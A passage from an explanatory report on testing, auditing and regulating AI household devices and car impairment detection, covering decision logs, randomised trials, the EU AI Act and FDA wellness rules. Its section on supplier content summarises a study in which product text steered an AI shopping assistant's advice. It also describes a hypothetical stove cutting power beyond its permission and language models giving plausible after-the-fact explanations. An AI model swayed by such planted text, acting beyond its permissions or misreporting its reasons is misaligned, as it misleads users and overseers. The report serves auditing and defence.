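The test should also include long periods when the device should do nothing. Tang and colleagues recommend counting false interventions per hour over a complete recording, including quiet periods. HALO scored only selected moments, so it couldn't produce that figure. Suppose the pass mark is fewer than one false power cut per kitchen per year. The tester needs three kitchen-years without a false cut, which 100 homes can supply in 11 days. If one false cut occurs, the test must run for about 17 days to support the same conclusion.

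Here is how a set of pass marks might look for Maria's stove. The figures are invented.

| Test | Amount of testing | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten pan, empty kitchen | 300 staged pans | An alarm in time for every pan |
| Ordinary cooking | 100 homes for 11 days | No false power cuts |
| Permission check | Every combination of inputs | No action outside the record |
| Cancel button | 300 countdowns | Every countdown stops |

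Tang and colleagues count an alert as correct only if it comes in time, meaning while help would still be useful. They also match each event to at most one alert, so if a stove beeps five times about one forgotten pan, at most one beep counts as correct. If a stove sounds 30 alerts for 20 forgotten pans and 16 alerts match, it has caught 80% of the pans, but only 53% of its alerts were correct.

The 100 homes should include some with small kitchens, pets and people who cook at 3 a.m. Results from 11 days in August may not hold in December. A tester can save the recordings and replay them whenever the maker changes the software. This can reveal new false alarms, but not how a cook would have reacted to them.

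### A machine that breathes like a drunk driver

Testers can easily set up a hot pan, but a drunk driver is much harder to reproduce consistently. This is one reason NHTSA still has no standard for the impairment detection that Section 24220 requires. By law, NHTSA's test must be specific enough that a carmaker certifying a car can be certain whether it would pass.

Volunteers who have been drinking can't provide that certainty, because their breath varies from person to person and minute to minute. NHTSA has instead developed a prototype device that simulates an impaired person's breath. A tester can set the alcohol level and repeat exactly the same breath. The agency is also exploring a stand-in for a finger, to test sensors that shine light into the skin.

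Before NHTSA can test cars with a device that produces a repeatable breath, it has to confirm that the device imitates real breath well enough, and then work out how the car itself affects the sensor's reading. An open window or a drunk passenger could presumably change it. This research can't yet be done on a production car, because none has a built-in breath or touch sensor. Some American states run test vehicles with breath sensors, but the driver has to blow towards the sensors, so they don't meet the law's requirement for passive detection.

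According to NHTSA, cameras that detect drunk drivers will need different test tools from breath sensors. Testers can use a simulated breath with a known alcohol content to check a breath sensor, but there is no agreed standard for how much a drunk person's eyelids should droop. A watch that claims to detect sadness would be even harder to test.

### Safety ratings

Ratings can reward a feature before any law requires it. Euro NCAP already awards points to cars that detect a child left inside or stop when the driver doesn't respond. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American group funded by insurers, has announced that by 2030 its Top Safety Pick+ award criteria will include features that address risky behaviour such as impaired driving. NHTSA is considering adding information about impairment technology to its ratings programme.

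Ratings suit immature technology because a carmaker that can't yet meet the criteria loses points instead of the right to sell the car. But a rating can mislead if it counts only the impaired drivers a car catches. Suppose one car catches 95 of 100 and raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours, while another catches 97 and raises one every ten hours. The second car would score higher, even though its owners are more likely to switch the system off. Raters should publish both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and should retest a car after an update that changes how it detects impairment or responds to it.

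### What a decision log must hold

After sale, the main evidence is a *decision log*, a record of what the device did and on what basis. Tang and colleagues list the minimum contents for research, and most of them suit an audit as well. One entry for Maria's stove might be:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| What the stove sensed | Pan at 260°C, no movement for six minutes |
| Permission relied on | Power cut, valid until 1 December 2027 |
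| Options considered | Stay silent, sound the alarm, or sound it and then cut the power |
| Confidence | 70% that nobody is watching the pan |
| Action | Alarm, then power cut after 30 seconds |
| Maria's response | None during the alarm; power restored nine minutes later |
| Software | Version 4.2, which always chooses this action under these conditions |

The stove has to write the entry as it acts. Tang and colleagues warn against explanations written afterwards that have little to do with the actual decision, a particular risk with language models because they can easily produce a plausible reason.

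The log must also include checks that didn't trigger an alarm, so that an auditor can find the ones that should have. An entry for every second would create a detailed record of Maria's life, so the stove could log every check that came close to triggering an alarm, plus a random 1% of the other silent checks.

Even this shorter log shows when Maria eats and when she leaves the kitchen. To reduce the intrusion, the stove can store "no movement for six minutes" instead of video. It can keep entries on the device, delete them after 30 days as her permission record requires, and send the maker only totals for each software version. An auditor would need her approval to copy anything more.

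Each entry can contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that the maker can't quietly remove an embarrassing one. If anyone alters or removes an entry, the codes no longer match. The auditor also needs a copy of the latest code kept outside the maker's control, because otherwise the maker could recalculate all the codes.

### An audit of one month

Suppose Maria lets an auditor read her stove's log for November, when she cooked for 40 hours, and the auditor asks her about each alarm. The figure is invented.

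| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 12, of which 3 were for pans she had forgotten | 9 false alarms, one per 4.4 hours of cooking |
| Cancellations | 10, all of which stopped the countdown | Pass |
| Power cuts | 2, both for forgotten pans, but one after only three minutes without movement | One breach of permission |
| Silence | No alarm for one forgotten pan that stayed above 250°C for 20 minutes | One missed hazard |
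| Confidence | 70% on average across the 12 alarms | About 8 should have been correct, but 3 were |

The stove cut the power early, which may have prevented a fire. Someone who weighs expected benefit against harm might pass the stove, but Maria had permitted a cut only after five minutes without movement. The auditor should report the early cut as a breach even if it prevented a fire.

The sensor missed the hazard because it classified the movements of Maria's cat as a person's. An audit of alarms alone would not have found this error.

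The stove is probably overconfident, which is a serious fault. If each alarm really had a 70% chance of being correct, three or fewer correct alarms out of 12 would happen only about once in 600 months. The maker may have trained the stove on balanced data and forgotten to correct for how rare real hazards are. One month is long enough to find this fault and the breach, but far too short to show whether the stove prevents fires.

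### Why logs alone can't show benefit

Maria restored the power nine minutes after one of the cuts, and the log can't show what would have happened without that cut. She might have smelled the oil a minute later, or the kitchen might have burned.

Comparing many logs doesn't solve the problem if the device chose when to act. Suppose a stove sends reminders mostly when the cook is nearby, and 95% of the pans that get a reminder would have been safe anyway. It stays silent mostly when the cook is out, and only 60% of the pans that get no reminder turn out safe. Even if the reminders had no effect, they would appear to raise the share of safe pans from 60% to 95%.

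Feng likewise warns that a car's prompts may seem to help drivers only because the car issued them in easier situations or to more responsive people. Feng therefore wants researchers to record the rule behind each decision to intervene or not, and to compare randomly assigned messages in driving simulators.

### Micro-randomised trials

A *micro-randomised trial* randomly sends or withholds each possible prompt, so the same person goes through many small experiments. The basic estimate is simple:

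Effect of a prompt = average outcome when sent − average outcome when withheld

Because chance decides which moments get a prompt, the two sets of moments should otherwise be alike on average.

The best-known example is HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) tested it on 44 adults for six weeks in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*. Up to five times a day, at times each person had chosen, the app randomly sent either an activity suggestion or nothing, which allowed up to 9,240 small experiments. After each one, the researchers counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes.

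A suggestion added an average of 35 steps to a typical 253, a 14% increase, though this could plausibly have been chance (*p* = 0.06). Suggestions to take a walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. A walking suggestion added 271 steps at the start of the study, but the effect had disappeared by day 28.

A two-week trial of HeartSteps would have made it look much more effective than it was, because its effect faded over time. The effect of diet prompts on a fridge could fade too, so a maker that advertises a benefit should test for months. It should also choose carefully which outcome to measure, because more steps in half an hour don't guarantee more walking over the day, let alone better health.

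Such evidence is scarce for newer AI systems. Tang and colleagues compared 13 datasets and studies of proactive assistance, and 11 of them measured no outcomes for people. The other two covered only short sessions. One tested smart glasses with 12 participants. The other studied a classroom assistant that 1,508 students used for a semester, but it couldn't link results to individual students over time. None of the 13 used a design that could show a long-term benefit.

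No ethics board should let a maker randomly withhold fire alarms. A trial could instead randomise whether the device sends minor reminders, or whether it sends a reminder immediately or a minute later while the ordinary alarm keeps working. Fires are too rare to use as the outcome, but the trial could measure how long pans stay dangerously hot. Owners would have to agree to take part. Tang and colleagues would limit such trials to cases where experts are unsure which choice is better, and would require ethics approval and safeguards.

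### Estimating a new rule from old logs

If a device already makes some of its choices at random, its old logs can help a maker to estimate how a new rule would perform. The method gives more weight to the choices that the new rule would make more often:

Estimated value = average of [ π(*a*) / μ(*a*) × *R* ]

- *a* is the action that the device took.
- μ(*a*) is the probability that the old rule would choose that action in that situation.
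- π(*a*) is the probability that the new rule would choose it.
- *R* is how well things turned out.

Suppose the old rule sent a reminder 20% of the time and the new one would send it 80% of the time. Of 100 cases logged under the old rule, the 20 with a reminder had an average outcome of 5, and the 80 without one had an average of 2. Each case with a reminder is weighted by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each case without one by 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The estimated average outcome under the new rule is (20 × 4 × 5 + 80 × 0.25 × 2) / 100 = 4.4, compared with 2.6 under the old one.

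Reweighting fails completely if the device never took the action under the old rule. If a stove has never sent a reminder below 200°C, its logs contain no such cases to reweight, and no statistical method can recover them. Many devices follow fixed rules that always produce the same choice in the same situation, so their logs are of little use for this purpose.

The estimate can also mislead when the old rule relied on something missing from the log, such as whether anyone was at home. Long sequences are another problem because the weights multiply. If one kitchen's log contains ten decisions in a row with a weight of 4 each, the last outcome counts more than a million times, so a single lucky evening can dominate the result.

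A maker that wants useful logs therefore has to plan for them. It could randomise a small share of harmless reminders and record the probability used each time, without randomising alarms or power cuts.

### Misleading content from suppliers

A device can pass every test and later go wrong because of content it receives from outsiders. A fridge may read product descriptions from food companies, and a car may read a charging network's listings. Whoever writes that content can try to influence the device's advice.

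Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), using a shopping and planning assistant built on GPT-5. A supplier could change only the text attached to its own product and had no access to the user's data. Six AI models, including GPT-5, played the users.

In all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user, the supplier's text raised the share of users who approved its product. The average rise was between 34 and 77 percentage points, depending on the environment. The supplier didn't need to know anything about the user, because the assistant looked up the user's preferences and explained how the product suited them. Simulated users may be easier to persuade than people, so the size of the effect in real homes is unknown.

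A permission check wouldn't detect that a supplier's text is influencing a fridge's suggestions, because the fridge has permission to suggest food, and the suggestion may be accurate and suit the person's needs. A tester can use Wang and colleagues' method of keeping the product facts the same and changing only the supplier's extra text. If the advice changes, the supplier's text is influencing it. After sale, the device's log should identify the outside content that contributed to each suggestion. Content from suppliers should never be able to trigger a physical action or add a permission.

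### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on AI. It bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties, so most of the provisions that matter for welfare devices don't apply yet.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education |
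| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including a duty to inform people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for a list of uses that includes emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in regulated products |

The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists manipulation first among nine banned practices. The ban covers only systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or are likely to. Harm can build up over time, but it would be hard to prove that a fridge's nightly snack prompts had made someone ill.

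The ban on emotion recognition has an exception for medical and safety reasons. The Act also treats tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion, so a delivery company can use a camera to detect drowsiness. It generally can't use the same camera to judge whether a driver is bored. Emotion recognition is legal at home. Organisations that use it must inform the people it analyses, but this duty doesn't apply to someone using a device privately, so a dinner guest may never learn that a device analysed their emotions.

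The Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. People must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The system must also keep logs automatically. These requirements resemble those for a good override and decision log, but few household devices will have to meet them.

AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendment excludes features used solely for convenience or assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates this change to 2 August 2028. EU law requires outside assessment of gas appliances but lets makers assess most electric ones themselves. So software that shuts off a gas ring will probably be high-risk, while software that cuts the power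 to an electric ring probably won't be, even though burning oil is just as dangerous on either.

Cars fall under separate vehicle laws, and the AI Act's oversight duties don't apply to them directly. Existing products also get a long grace period. If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

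The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that standards bodies had published only one of the standards that makers can follow to show compliance. That standard covers how a company manages quality, not how a device should treat a person.

### The American line between wellness and medicine

In the United States, how a health feature is regulated depends largely on what its maker claims about it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, says the agency doesn't intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness, such as those for managing stress, sleep and weight. The guidance isn't legally binding.

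The previous version of the FDA's guidance on general wellness products dated from 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that wearables and some AI applications had since made the boundary between wellness products and medical devices less clear. Under certain conditions, the new version lets a wellness product estimate blood pressure, glucose or heart-rate variability from non-invasive sensors. The product can't claim to diagnose or manage a disease or guide treatment. If it displays values that look clinical, the maker must have validated them.

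A wellness product may suggest that a professional evaluation could help, but it can't name a disease, call a reading abnormal, give a clinical threshold or provide ongoing alerts for managing a condition. An alert for high blood pressure, like the Apple Watch's, counts as a medical function because it names a disease.

The FDA enforces the boundary. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, alleging that the company had marketed a blood-pressure feature without the required clearance. The National Law Review reports that the agency pointed to WHOOP's daily estimates and its use of the phrase "medical grade".

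The policy is reasonable for a step counter, but it gives makers a reason to be vague. A watch that displays "you may want to see a professional" gets less scrutiny than one that warns of high blood pressure, even if both use the same sensor. The wearer of the first watch learns less, and nobody outside the company has to check how often it is wrong. Stress features also get less scrutiny, although sensors measure stress poorly.

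### What no regulator checks

The FDA states that coverage by its wellness policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. To decide whether a product is low risk, the FDA considers whether it is invasive or implanted, or uses a technology, such as lasers, that could be unsafe without specific controls. These criteria don't cover how often a watch interrupts someone for no reason, or whether a message to a relative was justified.

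Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's policy requires anyone to compare a household device's actions with a permission record like Maria's. Data-protection law covers her consent to the use of her data, but not to a power cut. Makers of ordinary appliances also don't have to publish false alarms per hour, run a randomised trial before claiming prompts improve health, or repeat an independent test of the device's decisions after each update.

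Regulators often depend on others to find problems before they can act. A newspaper, for example, exposed GM's sales of driving data. Consumer groups could do similar work for household devices. If 100 owners each shared a month of logs from their kitchens, a group would have more than eight years of combined records, enough to check a maker's claim that its device wrongly cuts the power less than once a year. Makers would have to let owners copy their own logs for this to work.
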